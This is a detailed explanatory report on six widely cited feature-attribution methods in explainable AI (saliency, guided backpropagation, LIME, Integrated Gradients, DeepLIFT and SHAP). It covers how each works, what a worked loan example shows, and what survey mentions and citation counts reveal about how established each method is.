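# The most-cited explainability methods: LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, saliency and guided backpropagation

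## Feature attribution and the six methods

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to make model predictions understandable to people. Much of it deals with models too complex to follow by reading them, such as deep neural networks, which make each prediction through millions of small calculations. One common kind of explanation is the *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its contribution to one prediction. Surveys of the field repeatedly cover a small group of attribution methods, including saliency, guided backpropagation, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP.

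### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 0.5 or more. An applicant scores 0.35, so the bank turns her down. A typical applicant would score 0.60. An attribution method might return −0.30 for her existing debts, +0.10 for her income and −0.05 for her short time in her job. These numbers add up to −0.25, the gap between her score and the typical one. She can see from them that her debts hurt her score most and that her income helped, but not enough to get her the loan.

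The EU AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) read Article 86 as entitling people in her position to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, so that they can contest it. A list of attributions could form part of that explanation, but it may not be enough. The scores that Sovrano and colleagues give to each method measure only its potential for compliance.

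Developers, by contrast, want attributions so they can find faults that test accuracy doesn't reveal. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) recall a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome the model was supposed to predict. A model that relies on the ID number can look accurate on test data and still be useless for new patients. Developers can spot this fault when an attribution ranks the ID number near the top.

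*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from causal analysis and from the broader category of explanation, which also includes rules, comparable past cases and counterfactuals ("with 3,000 euros less debt you would have got the loan"). The −0.30 for debt does not mean that paying off the debt would raise the applicant's score by 0.30, because the repayment might empty her savings account, and the model may weigh debt differently once her other figures change. According to Sarpong and Commey, most attribution methods measure associations relative to a reference, and these can be read as causal only under assumptions about the data that researchers rarely state.

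### Terms

All six methods are *post hoc*, meaning that they are applied after training and don't change the model. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in contrasting this approach with models that are interpretable from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules for grading the risk that a breast mass is malignant. A doctor who reads those rules is reading the model itself, whereas a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and may misdescribe it. The degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relies on is called its *faithfulness*.

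The six methods are also *local*: each explains one prediction at one input, while a *global* method describes the model's behaviour as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal overall but little in a particular case, or the reverse. For example, time in the job might have little effect on the bank's scores in general but still lead the bank to reject one application.

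A *model-agnostic* method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. By definition, it has no access to the model's weights or structure, according to *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. A *model-specific* method needs those internals. An outside auditor who can only submit applications to the bank's model and read the scores can therefore use LIME, but would need the network itself to compute saliency.

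The *gradient* of a model at an input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. If increasing income by 0.01, on the model's scale, raises the score by 0.002, the slope for income is 0.2. For a neural network, a single pass backwards from the output to the input (backpropagation) computes all the slopes. The slopes hold only very close to that input.

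A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) is a standard building block of such networks. It computes max(0, z), so a positive signal z passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. When z is negative, the unit is off and its slope is zero, so a small change in the features does not change its output.

A *baseline* is the reference input against which a method explains a prediction; for the bank it was the typical applicant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using one by noting that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so the baseline has to represent absence, and for image networks they suggest an all-black image. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*,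 advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they either used the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline or averaged the results over shuffled copies of each sequence.

The choice of baseline affects the attributions. The woman at the bank has a shortfall of 0.25 to explain when compared with the typical applicant, but 0.15 when compared with someone who was barely approved with 0.50, and her debts may well account for a different share of that smaller shortfall. With either baseline, the attributions should ideally add up to the prediction minus the baseline's prediction. This property is called *completeness*, and some of the six methods lack it.

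Sundararajan and colleagues give a general definition of an attribution for a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′ as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). This leaves "contribution" undefined, and the methods differ in how they define it.

### The six methods

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced *saliency*, which scores each pixel of an image by the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced *guided backpropagation*, which alters the backward pass to discard negative gradients at each ReLU unit. *LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations; Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) fits a simple model to a black-box model's outputs near one input.

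The remaining three date from 2017. *Integrated Gradients*, by Sundararajan and colleagues, sums gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input. *DeepLIFT*, by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from a baseline back through the network's layers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, by Lundberg and Lee, proposed *SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that compute or estimate the Shapley values of features. In cooperative game theory, a player's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players could join.

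| Method | Paper | What it needs from the model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | gradients | none |
| Guided backpropagation | Springenberg and colleagues, 2014 | a modified backward pass | none |
| LIME | Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | inputs and outputs | implicit: missing words, greyed-out image patches |
| Integrated Gradients | Sundararajan and colleagues, 2017 | gradients | the user picks one |
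| DeepLIFT | Shrikumar and colleagues, 2017 | activations in every layer | the user picks one |
| SHAP | Lundberg and Lee, 2017 | depends on the version | the average prediction over the data |

SHAP can be model-agnostic or model-specific because Lundberg and Lee describe estimators of both kinds. The baseline entries for saliency and guided backpropagation are empty because these methods use no reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this a defect because such methods describe the output only at the input itself, not over a range of inputs.

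The dates are somewhat approximate. The saliency paper appeared online in 2013 and at a workshop in 2014, and the Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT papers cite 2016 versions of each other's work and of Lundberg and Lee's. The methods also draw on older ideas. Simonyan and colleagues credit an earlier use of a similar technique in Bayesian classification, and Lundberg and Lee list three earlier proposals for explaining predictions with Shapley values.

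The six methods are also related to one another. Lundberg and Lee place LIME and DeepLIFT in the same mathematical class as SHAP, while *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats LIME as an approximation to the gradient and groups it with the gradient methods.

The word "saliency" has several meanings. Simonyan and colleagues called their pictures class saliency maps in 2013, and people now use the name for pictures of attributions from almost any method, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM (a method outside the six that makes coarse maps from an image network's last convolutional layer). In other parts of computer vision, a saliency map shows where people's eyes land first. When Sarpong and Commey searched the literature for their survey, one of their queries treated "attribution" and "saliency" as alternatives. That is sensible for finding papers, but counting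 every mention of "saliency maps" as a use of the 2013 method would give too high a number, because an author may mean the whole family. Below, *saliency* means only the plain gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues, and *heatmap* means a picture of attributions from any method.

### Four senses of "established"

People who call these methods established can mean at least four things: that surveys mention them, that other papers cite them, that practitioners use them, or that someone has shown they work. Each claim needs its own evidence, and for a given method that evidence can be strong for one claim and weak for another.

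The evidence for mentions is a *survey count*, the number of survey papers that mention a method. Sovrano and colleagues counted mentions in 30 surveys, but only of methods that run on any class of model. LIME and SHAP were eligible and the other four were not, so the absence of those four is not evidence of how often surveys mention them. Survey writers also read earlier surveys (Sarpong and Commey compare theirs with ten), so thirty mentions represent fewer than thirty independent judgements.

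Citations of the original paper measure its influence on later papers, which is broader than the influence of the method. This is a particular problem for guided backpropagation, because *Striving for Simplicity* is mainly about whether image-recognition networks need a component called max-pooling. It presents guided backpropagation in one subsection near the end, as a tool for looking inside the resulting network, so somebody who cites the paper may have no interest in attribution. Simonyan and colleagues likewise present saliency together with a second technique, which generates an artificial image typical of a class. Researchers also cite papers to criticize them.

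Researchers can measure how widely a method is used by reviewing applied studies and asking practitioners. Wide use is evidence that a method is available and convenient for the task, which has some value. Sundararajan and colleagues promote Integrated Gradients partly because it needs only a few calls to the gradient operation in standard neural-network software and a novice can apply it. But an easy method may spread whether or not its attributions are faithful to the model.

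There is no agreed standard for proving that a method works. Marcinkevičs and Vogt borrow a scheme for evaluating explanations from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. The most demanding test gives the explanations to experts doing their real job, such as doctors making diagnoses, and compares their performance with a reasonable baseline. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, recruited people online and asked them to use explanations to pick the better of two text classifiers. The least demanding test involves no human participants. For example, Shrikumar and colleagues masked the pixels that each method rated important in images of handwritten digits and measured how far the classifier's performance fell.

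Sundararajan and colleagues distrust tests of this last kind. An image with altered pixels may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and its score may drop for that reason alone. They report that no empirical test they could think of could separate the effects of unusual altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. So they turned to axioms, properties that any attribution ought to have, and asked which methods provably have them. Their worry seems well founded to me, but a proof that a method always satisfies completeness doesn't establish whether the refused applicant understands her refusal any better. Proofs, controlled tests and experiments with people all bear on whether a method works, and none can replace the others.

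### A small function to divide

A model with two inputs and a single ReLU unit is enough to make the methods disagree:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-input version of this function, and Shrikumar and colleagues draw a two-input network that behaves the same way. For example, a lender might count income x₁ and savings x₂ as security, and stop counting when the total reaches 1. The output is x₁ + x₂ up to that point and stays at 1 beyond it.

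Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 0.5). At the baseline, the ReLU unit passes on 1 and the output is 0. At the input, the unit receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and passes on 0, so the output is 1. A complete attribution must divide this increase of 1 between income and savings.

Adding each input to the baseline on its own gives income a credit of 1, since f(1, 0) = 1, and savings a credit of 0.5, since f(0, 0.5) = 0.5. These credits add up to 1.5, which is more than the total rise of 1. Removing each input from the full application gives too little credit. The output stays at 1 without savings and falls to 0.5 without income, so the two losses add up to only half of the rise. Small changes to either input don't help, because the function is flat around (1, 0.5). This leaves open how to divide the 1 between income and savings. One could argue that savings deserve no credit, because income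 was sufficient without them. One could also argue that if the lender had counted savings first, they would have accounted for half of the rise and left only the other half to income.

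## Which methods the survey papers mention most

Sovrano and colleagues provide the clearest recent count of mentions, which they made to find widely used methods to score against the AI Act. They collected 30 surveys, which together covered over 100 explanation algorithms, and checked how many surveys cited each one. About 82% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than five surveys, and only about 9% appeared in ten or more.

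This long tail exists partly because researchers invent methods faster than anyone can survey them. *Position* (2026), which used a large language model to analyse 617 XAI papers, reports that 77% of them, or about 475, propose a new method. No survey can cover that many, so most new methods will get a mention or two at best, however good they are.

### What the count covers

Sovrano and colleagues searched Google Scholar for texts containing "survey" or "systematic review" and one of the phrases "explainable AI algorithms", "interpretable ML algorithms" or "XAI algorithms". They excluded results from the main preprint server for computer science. They kept surveys from 2022 or later with at least ten citations, but waived the citation minimum for work from the previous twelve months. They ignored models that people can read directly, except for decision trees and rule lists used as simplified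 approximations of a black-box model.

The count leaves out surveys that use "XAI methods" or "XAI techniques" but never "XAI algorithms", because the search would not find them. The citation rule favours widely read surveys, including those read by people who later wrote surveys of their own.

The paper gives no figure for any individual method, and it doesn't list the 30 surveys, so readers can't repeat the count. It is therefore impossible to tell from it whether SHAP is ahead of LIME, or whether either of them appears in all 30. What the paper does give is a threshold, since Sovrano and colleagues say they concentrated on algorithms cited in at least ten surveys, and a list of the ten methods they went on to score:

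- LIME and SHAP;
- surrogate decision trees, RuleFit and RuleSHAP, which describe a model through branches or rules;
- partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies, and individual conditional expectation curves, which show the same thing case by case;
- Anchors, which finds a short if-then rule that is nearly enough on its own to fix the prediction;
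- CEM and DiCE, which look for small changes to the input that would alter the outcome, or for the features that hold it in place.

The ten methods cannot all have been selected by count. RuleSHAP comes from a preprint that Sovrano himself posted in 2025, and it is hard to see how ten surveys could have covered it in time. The other nine roughly match the 91% figure if the total was only slightly over 100. LIME and SHAP therefore very probably passed the threshold, which would put each in at least a third of these surveys. This is good evidence that surveys regularly cover both, but it is inferred from a cut-off and a list.

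A survey paper can also treat a method as standard and still rate it poorly. Sovrano and colleagues rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. LIME scored no higher than 3 on any of them, and it scored 1 for stability and for resistance to deliberate manipulation. These scores are rough comparative judgements that ChatGPT drafted and the researchers then changed, every one.

### Three reviews of reviews

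Sovrano and colleagues considered only model-agnostic methods, so their count can include only LIME and SHAP out of the six. Three other teams have reviewed XAI surveys without that restriction. All three name methods they consider prominent, but none counted mentions.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed over 70 surveys and described more than 50 of them individually. For each survey they considered the focus, length, intended readers, year and citations per year. They illustrated their scheme for classifying methods with more than 50 examples, chosen for diversity and recency. Inclusion among these examples is therefore poor evidence of popularity, since a little-known method could be chosen because it fit an unusual category.

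In their history of the field, Schwalbe and Finzel name three of the most prominent methods for deep learning, especially in computer vision: LIME, Grad-CAM and *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through a network and divides each unit's share among the units that feed it. Only LIME is among the six methods this report covers. Citations that use the journal issue's date, 2024, may make the survey look newer than it is, since its literature search covered 2010 to 2021.

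*XAIR* (2023), by researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and the company Software AG, draws on a larger pool. The team searched several databases for reviews from 2018 to 2022 and kept 227 of the 1,327 results. About 44% of these reviews dealt mainly with the design of explanation methods and 15% with particular use cases. Health care was the most common field of application, at about 23%, while more than half of the reviews had no particular field. The team published no comparable breakdown by method.

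*XAIR* does describe the methods it treats as most prominent, and of the three papers, its selection is closest to the six. It explains LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation, and adds LRP and Grad-CAM. It includes the plain gradient only as a naive first attempt, and rejects it as a measure of feature importance for two reasons. The gradient can be almost zero where the model's output has levelled off, as with the lender who stops counting security once the total reaches 1, and it can jump suddenly between nearly identical inputs. *XAIR* presents Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT as fixes for these problems. Anyone tallying mentions would have to decide whether this discussion of the gradient counts as a mention of saliency.

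For *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the third team, at the University of Twente and Saxion University in the Netherlands, included only systematic reviews, which have an explicit search and selection procedure. They gathered 197 distinct articles from five databases and one manual addition, then kept 40 after screening and a quality check. They made a grid of twelve categories of explanation, such as heatmaps, feature importance and counterfactuals, against characteristics such as the type of data or model. A cell contains a reference if at least one review mentioned that combination.

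A grid like this records only whether the reviews describe a method for a given type of model. If thirty reviews describe heatmaps for neural networks and one describes heatmaps for support vector machines (an older kind of classifier), the two filled cells look the same. This prevents anyone from counting a method twice because several reviews describe it, but it also hides how often each method appears. The team suggest measuring the volume of research as a next step. They call LIME and SHAP two of the most popular XAI methods, but they support this with links to the software documentation and no count.

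### A sample of surveys

No survey seems to have ranked exactly these six methods by mentions, so the list is a synthesis. It includes LIME and SHAP because a count supports them, and the other four because surveys often describe them when discussing neural networks.

Eight surveys, chosen mainly for recency, give an idea of how often surveys mention these methods, but they are far too few to produce a ranking. The most recent are Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods and two medical reviews, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) and *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026). *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) introduce the methods while discussing other subjects. *XAIR* and two older surveys, *Benchmarking and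 Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) and *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), are included for comparison. Each survey may also mention methods missing from its row.

| Survey | Year | Of the six, at least | Grad-CAM or LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpong and Commey | 2026 | all six | both |
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* | 2026 | saliency, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP | both |
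| *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* | 2026 | LIME, SHAP | none noted |
| *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* | 2026 | saliency, SHAP | Grad-CAM |
| *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* | 2025 | guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, SHAP | Grad-CAM |
| *XAIR* | 2023 | guided backpropagation, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP | both |
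| *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* | 2021 | saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP | none noted |
| *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* | 2020 | guided backpropagation, LIME, SHAP | LRP |

SHAP appears in every row, and the other five methods each appear in at least four. But Grad-CAM appears in at least five rows and LRP in at least four, so how often surveys describe a method doesn't clearly justify limiting the list to these six. Leaving out Grad-CAM is defensible because it scores coarse regions of an image instead of individual input features. LRP is harder to exclude because, like DeepLIFT, it scores each input feature.

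The ambiguity of the word "saliency" also affects the table. The pathology review repeatedly lists "saliency maps" among the methods researchers have applied to different organs. For one study, it lists them next to Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, so the term probably means the plain gradient there. Elsewhere it could mean almost any heatmap.

### How survey lists come to resemble one another

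Agreement among surveys on a method such as LIME is less impressive than it would be if each survey writer had read the whole literature independently. Survey writers start from similar searches, read one another's surveys and reuse one another's categories, and each of these habits can put the same method into many surveys without anyone reassessing it.

Both the *XAIR* team and the Twente team searched Scopus and the databases of the two main professional societies in computing. The *XAIR* team accepted any paper described as a "review" or a "survey" and searched for "transparent", "responsible" and "interpretable" AI as well as "explainable". The Twente team accepted only systematic reviews or meta-analyses, and the *XAIR* team got nearly six times as many hits. Choices like these determine which surveys a review of reviews can count, and therefore which methods look standard.

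Some reviews even search for particular methods by name. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), for example, cites a systematic review of LIME and SHAP in the detection of Alzheimer's disease. Such a review will mention both methods however common they are in the field, and if it is included in a set of surveys, it adds one to the count for each.

Survey writers then find the same few works through each other's reference lists. Schwalbe and Finzel followed the references in each survey to find more surveys, which helps avoid omissions but leads back to works that earlier writers cited. They observe that survey writers discussing previous surveys usually concentrate on the best-known ones, such as Gilpin and colleagues (2018), Adadi and Berrada (2018) and Arrieta and colleagues (2020). Sarpong and Commey (2026) also name the first two among the foundational surveys. *XAIR* takes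 its definition of XAI from Adadi and Berrada, and Sovrano and colleagues cite Arrieta and colleagues as an example of existing work.

The Twente team relied on this overlap to save time. By following references, they found 27 more articles that met their criteria, but they didn't read them in full or use them in the results. They reasoned that the reviews they had already included cite these articles and so indirectly covered them. If that is right, adding the 27 would have increased the number of surveys without adding much new information. The 40 they did include must also repeat one another to some degree.

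A wrong citation sometimes hints that a description is second-hand. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* credits DeepLIFT to a 2021 paper by Li and colleagues, although Shrikumar and colleagues proposed it in 2017. This suggests that the writers learned about DeepLIFT from someone else's account. The paper also credits versions of SHAP to "Scott et al", which must be Scott Lundberg under his first name, but that error may just come from a scrambled reference file.

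Taxonomies are a less obvious route. The easiest way to divide a survey into chapters is to adopt an existing classification. Guidotti and colleagues published an influential one in 2018 that sorted methods by the form of the explanation and the type of black box. Vilone and Longo extended it in 2021. Nauta and colleagues built on it in 2023, and the Twente team adapted their version to get the twelve categories.

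The effect is visible in the Twente grid for problem types and model types, where 42 of the 64 filled cells, about two thirds, refer to one of just four related reviews, out of the 40 in the study. These are the three just mentioned and a 2022 review that the team list under the European Commission's name. The group of researchers is also small. Giulia Vilone, of Vilone and Longo, is also the second author of the count of 30 surveys.

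*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also cites overlapping sources for its classification. Its three sources include Schwalbe and Finzel's work and *Explainable AI*, a survey by Linardatos and colleagues. Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme merges several surveys, including that one, so the two citations are not independent support.

Writers who borrow a classification can choose different methods to illustrate it, but every category needs an example and the borrowed ones already contain familiar ones. For instance, the Twente team give LIME and SHAP as examples of feature importance. The next person to use their categories will probably keep both, since they would need a reason to replace them with something less familiar.

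Statisticians have a standard way to express how much dependence of this kind costs. Suppose n surveys each either include a method or leave it out, and let r be the correlation between any two of these decisions: 0 if they are independent, 1 if every survey copies the same list. As evidence about how often survey writers in general include the method, the n surveys are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

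independent ones. With n = 30 and r = 0.2, this comes to 30 / 6.8, or about 4.4. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 reduces 30 surveys to about 12. The value of r for XAI surveys is unknown, and the two figures are only illustrations. They do show that modest copying is enough to make a large pool of surveys much less informative than its size suggests.

This argument has limits. Two surveys may both include LIME because one copied the other, or because both writers kept meeting it in applied papers, in which case their agreement reflects LIME's use in applied research. Survey writers also add material of their own. Schwalbe and Finzel compared the most detailed discussions of what distinguishes one method from another and found that each had points the others lacked. The favourites also change with the subject, which wouldn't happen if survey writers simply copied a single list. Two reviews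 of medical imaging that *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) draws on both put Grad-CAM first and LRP second among methods for brain images, whereas in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of 105 studies, every post hoc method builds on LIME, SHAP or both.

Dependence between surveys also can't explain why LIME and SHAP were first listed. Their age probably helped, since both were at least four years old when the period covered by Sovrano and colleagues began, and a survey can only include what its writers have had time to read. A review of surveys takes even longer to include new methods. For example, the Twente team had to leave out a recent method that combines LIME with evolutionary algorithms because no systematic review had yet reported it.

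## Citation counts of the original papers

Nobody seems to have published citation counts for all six original papers from one database on one date. The closest is a June 2020 table that covers four of them. Later figures exist for LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but they come from different sources and most are undated. They are enough to show that SHAP has overtaken LIME, but not to rank all six papers.

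### LIME and SHAP change places

Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega compiled the 2020 table from Google Scholar citation counts for each method's paper. They published it in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners. LIME had 3,236 citations and SHAP had 1,212. LIME had collected twice as many citations per year, so being a year older explains only part of the gap. The table doesn't include the saliency or guided backpropagation papers.

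The latest dated citation count for LIME is 21,343, which Knab (2025) gives for 21 January 2025 in *Which LIME should I trust?* Knab describes these as citing papers "on ArXiv", the main preprint server for computer science, but probably meant the total in some citation database, because a personal website that lists machine learning papers has almost the same count, 21,085, for the LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. The same website lists 32,532 citations for the SHAP paper by Lundberg and Lee. It gives no database or date for either count, though its SHAP page was online by April 2026. A software company's website lists 7,396 citations for the Integrated Gradients paper by Sundararajan and colleagues, also without a database or date.

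| Method | Citations in June 2020 | Per year to 2020 | Later figure | Date of later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3,236 | 809 | 21,343 | January 2025 |
| SHAP | 1,212 | 404 | 32,532 | unknown, by April 2026 |
| Integrated Gradients | 696 | 232 | 7,396 | unknown, by May 2026 |
| DeepLIFT (2016 version) | 157 | 39 | – | – |
| Saliency | – | – | – | – |
| Guided backpropagation | – | – | – | – |
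| Grad-CAM, for comparison | 2,160 | 720 | – | – |

The yearly rates are rough. Each is the 2020 count divided by the number of calendar years since the publication year that Carrillo and colleagues list. In the later counts, LIME averages about 2,500 citations a year up to January 2025. SHAP averages at least 3,600 and Integrated Gradients at least 800, because an earlier date for either count would mean fewer years and a higher rate.

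The two counts on the personal website may date from different days, which could exaggerate SHAP's lead. The LIME figure is close to Knab's, which suggests it dates from around January 2025, while the SHAP figure may date from April 2026. If the databases are comparable, LIME gained roughly 4,000 citations a year between June 2020 and January 2025. Another fifteen months at that rate would bring it to about 26,000, still well below SHAP's 32,532, so SHAP appears to have overtaken LIME. Since 2020, SHAP's count has grown about 27-fold and LIME's between six- and sevenfold.

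The only recent evidence for DeepLIFT is a rank. Paper Digest places it sixth among papers from the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning, based on citations in research papers and granted patents (*Certificate of Recognition*, 2026). It places SHAP second among papers from NeurIPS 2017 (*Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper*, 2026). Ranks from different conferences can't be compared, but sixth place at a major conference suggests that DeepLIFT is more widely cited than its 157 citations in the 2020 table would indicate.

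### What the XAI literature cites

A total count mixes citations from XAI researchers with citations from everyone else. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, separated the two using a collection of 5,199 XAI papers retrieved in December 2022. A search found 3,101 papers with at least two of twenty keywords in the title or abstract. Jacovi took another 766 from curated lists and picked 648 by hand from the 2,000 works cited most by the papers collected so far. An automatic search through citations and references added 709, and a final check removed 25.

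LIME is the computer science paper that XAI papers in computer science cite most, with 1.4% of the citations, and SHAP is second with 1.0%. Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM have 0.6% each, layer-wise relevance propagation has 0.5%, and DeepLIFT's 2017 paper has 0.4%. Five of the six methods in this report are in the top ten.

These percentages are small because they are shares of all citations, not of papers. A paper cites any given work at most once, so the proportion of papers that cite LIME equals its share of citations multiplied by the average number of those citations per paper. Jacovi doesn't report that average, but if it were 30, for example, 1.4% of citations would mean that 42% of the papers cite LIME, and SHAP's 1.0% would mean 30%.

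The guided backpropagation paper is not in the top ten. XAI researchers may cite it less often, or it may never have entered the collection. Its title and main subject concern the design of image-recognition networks, so a search for words like "explainability" and "feature attribution" would probably miss it. None of the ten papers is a general paper about neural networks, which suggests that Jacovi ranked only papers that counted as XAI.

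None of the six original papers is among the ten computer science XAI papers that other fields cite most. A 1977 paper on finding influential observations in linear regression leads with 1.9%, and five of the ten are about measuring the importance of variables in random forests or neural networks. *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees*, by Lundberg and others, is the most closely related to the six, with 1.4%. It adapts SHAP to models built from decision trees.

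The division into fields is unreliable, however. Jacovi used the field labels in the Semantic Scholar database, and the psychology tables include two papers on attribution methods for neural networks. Jacovi also warns that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the label XAI.

LIME was still ahead of SHAP in Jacovi's collection at the end of 2022. SHAP's later lead in total citations may have come from overtaking LIME among XAI researchers after 2022, or most of it may come from researchers who apply SHAP in other fields and whose papers Jacovi didn't collect. The tree paper's place in the outside list fits the second explanation, though it is only one data point.

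### One method, several papers

Databases count citations for each paper, and several of the six methods have more than one paper. LIME has two from 2016 with the same title: the full conference paper and a five-page software demonstration that Ribeiro and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference. The personal website lists LIME's 21,085 citations under the computational linguistics conference. The demonstration is very unlikely to have received that many by itself, so some database has probably merged the two papers or attached the wrong conference to the full paper. Another database may list them separately and show a lower count for each.

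Preprints and small differences in how people write a reference cause the same problem. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, analysed 3,628 XAI articles from Scopus and found references to the same work written in several forms. Matching these forms reduced the number of distinct references from 177,225 to 147,228, about 17%. Counting citations before this step would have split some works' totals across several entries.

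DeepLIFT also has two papers, and the subtitle of the first is the full title of the second. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues wrote the first, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). Its abstract now opens with a note that it describes an older version and that readers should go to the newer one, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017. The 157 citations in the 2020 table are for the 2016 paper alone, while Jacovi's 0.4% is for the 2017 paper. Adding the two papers' citation counts would overstate the total, because some researchers cite both.

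SHAP's tree paper, published in 2020, had 176 citations by June of that year. Someone who applies SHAP to a tree model may reasonably cite only that paper, in which case the 2017 paper's citation count doesn't include that use. Together, the two papers had at most 1,388 citations in June 2020, still far fewer than LIME.

Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for publications, counts a citation only if the publisher has deposited the reference list and the reference matches a DOI in Crossref's records. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP preprint has a DOI from another agency, DataCite, so Crossref's count would miss citations to it. Both LIME papers have Crossref DOIs, so a comparison that used only Crossref would favour LIME, even if all the counts were taken on the same date.

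### Citations for something else

Some papers cite *Striving for Simplicity* for its network design rather than for guided backpropagation. The saliency paper has the same problem to a lesser degree. Simonyan and colleagues also showed how to use their maps to outline an object in an image without training on outlines, and how gradient methods relate to an earlier technique, deconvolutional networks. A researcher may cite the paper for either result without computing a saliency map.

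Partial dependence plots are a more extreme case. The 2020 table lists them with 10,353 citations, more than three times as many as LIME, but those citations are to Jerome Friedman's 2001 paper on gradient boosting, a popular way to build prediction models. Most people who cite the paper presumably do so for gradient boosting, not the plots.

Citation counts also leave out some uses of these methods. Data scientists who run the SHAP package inside a company usually publish nothing. Researchers who do publish may name the package or link to its documentation instead of citing the paper, as the Twente team did when they called LIME and SHAP popular.

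### Why researchers cite a method

A reference list doesn't show whether a researcher used a method or rejected it. Some researchers cite a method because they applied it. Park and Kim (2024), for example, used SHAP to work out which smartphone features customers prefer. Others cite methods for comparison, as Shrikumar and colleagues did when they tested DeepLIFT against earlier methods. Slack and others (2020) cite LIME and SHAP because they attacked both methods, showing how to manipulate the explanations without changing the model's predictions. A great many papers, including every survey in the previous section, mention the methods as background.

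A method can gain citations because of its well-known faults. Knab's review covers papers that address LIME's limitations or propose improvements to it, and there are enough of them to need a review and a regularly updated website. Each of these papers cites the original LIME paper. A better method that nobody felt the need to repair would gain fewer citations.

No published study seems to have sorted the citations of any of the six papers by purpose. A related analysis by Aria and colleagues groups the articles in their XAI collection by shared references and, separately, by shared vocabulary. The articles in one of the reference groups are linked by their citations of LIME and SHAP. Comparing the two groupings can show that articles on unrelated subjects draw on the same methods, but not whether a given article ran LIME or merely mentioned it, because the analysis doesn't use the sentences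 in which the citations occur.

The closest thing to a classification comes from business research. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) looked for papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and excluded those that only cited or mentioned them. Of the 181 papers they kept, 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME, so at least 7% used both. They did not sort the excluded papers into comparison, criticism and background. They also found that about 42.5% of the 181 papers treated the explanations as evidence about the world, such as what makes customers leave, although the methods describe only the model. Their paper warns against this practice, and the citation counts for both methods include critical papers like it.

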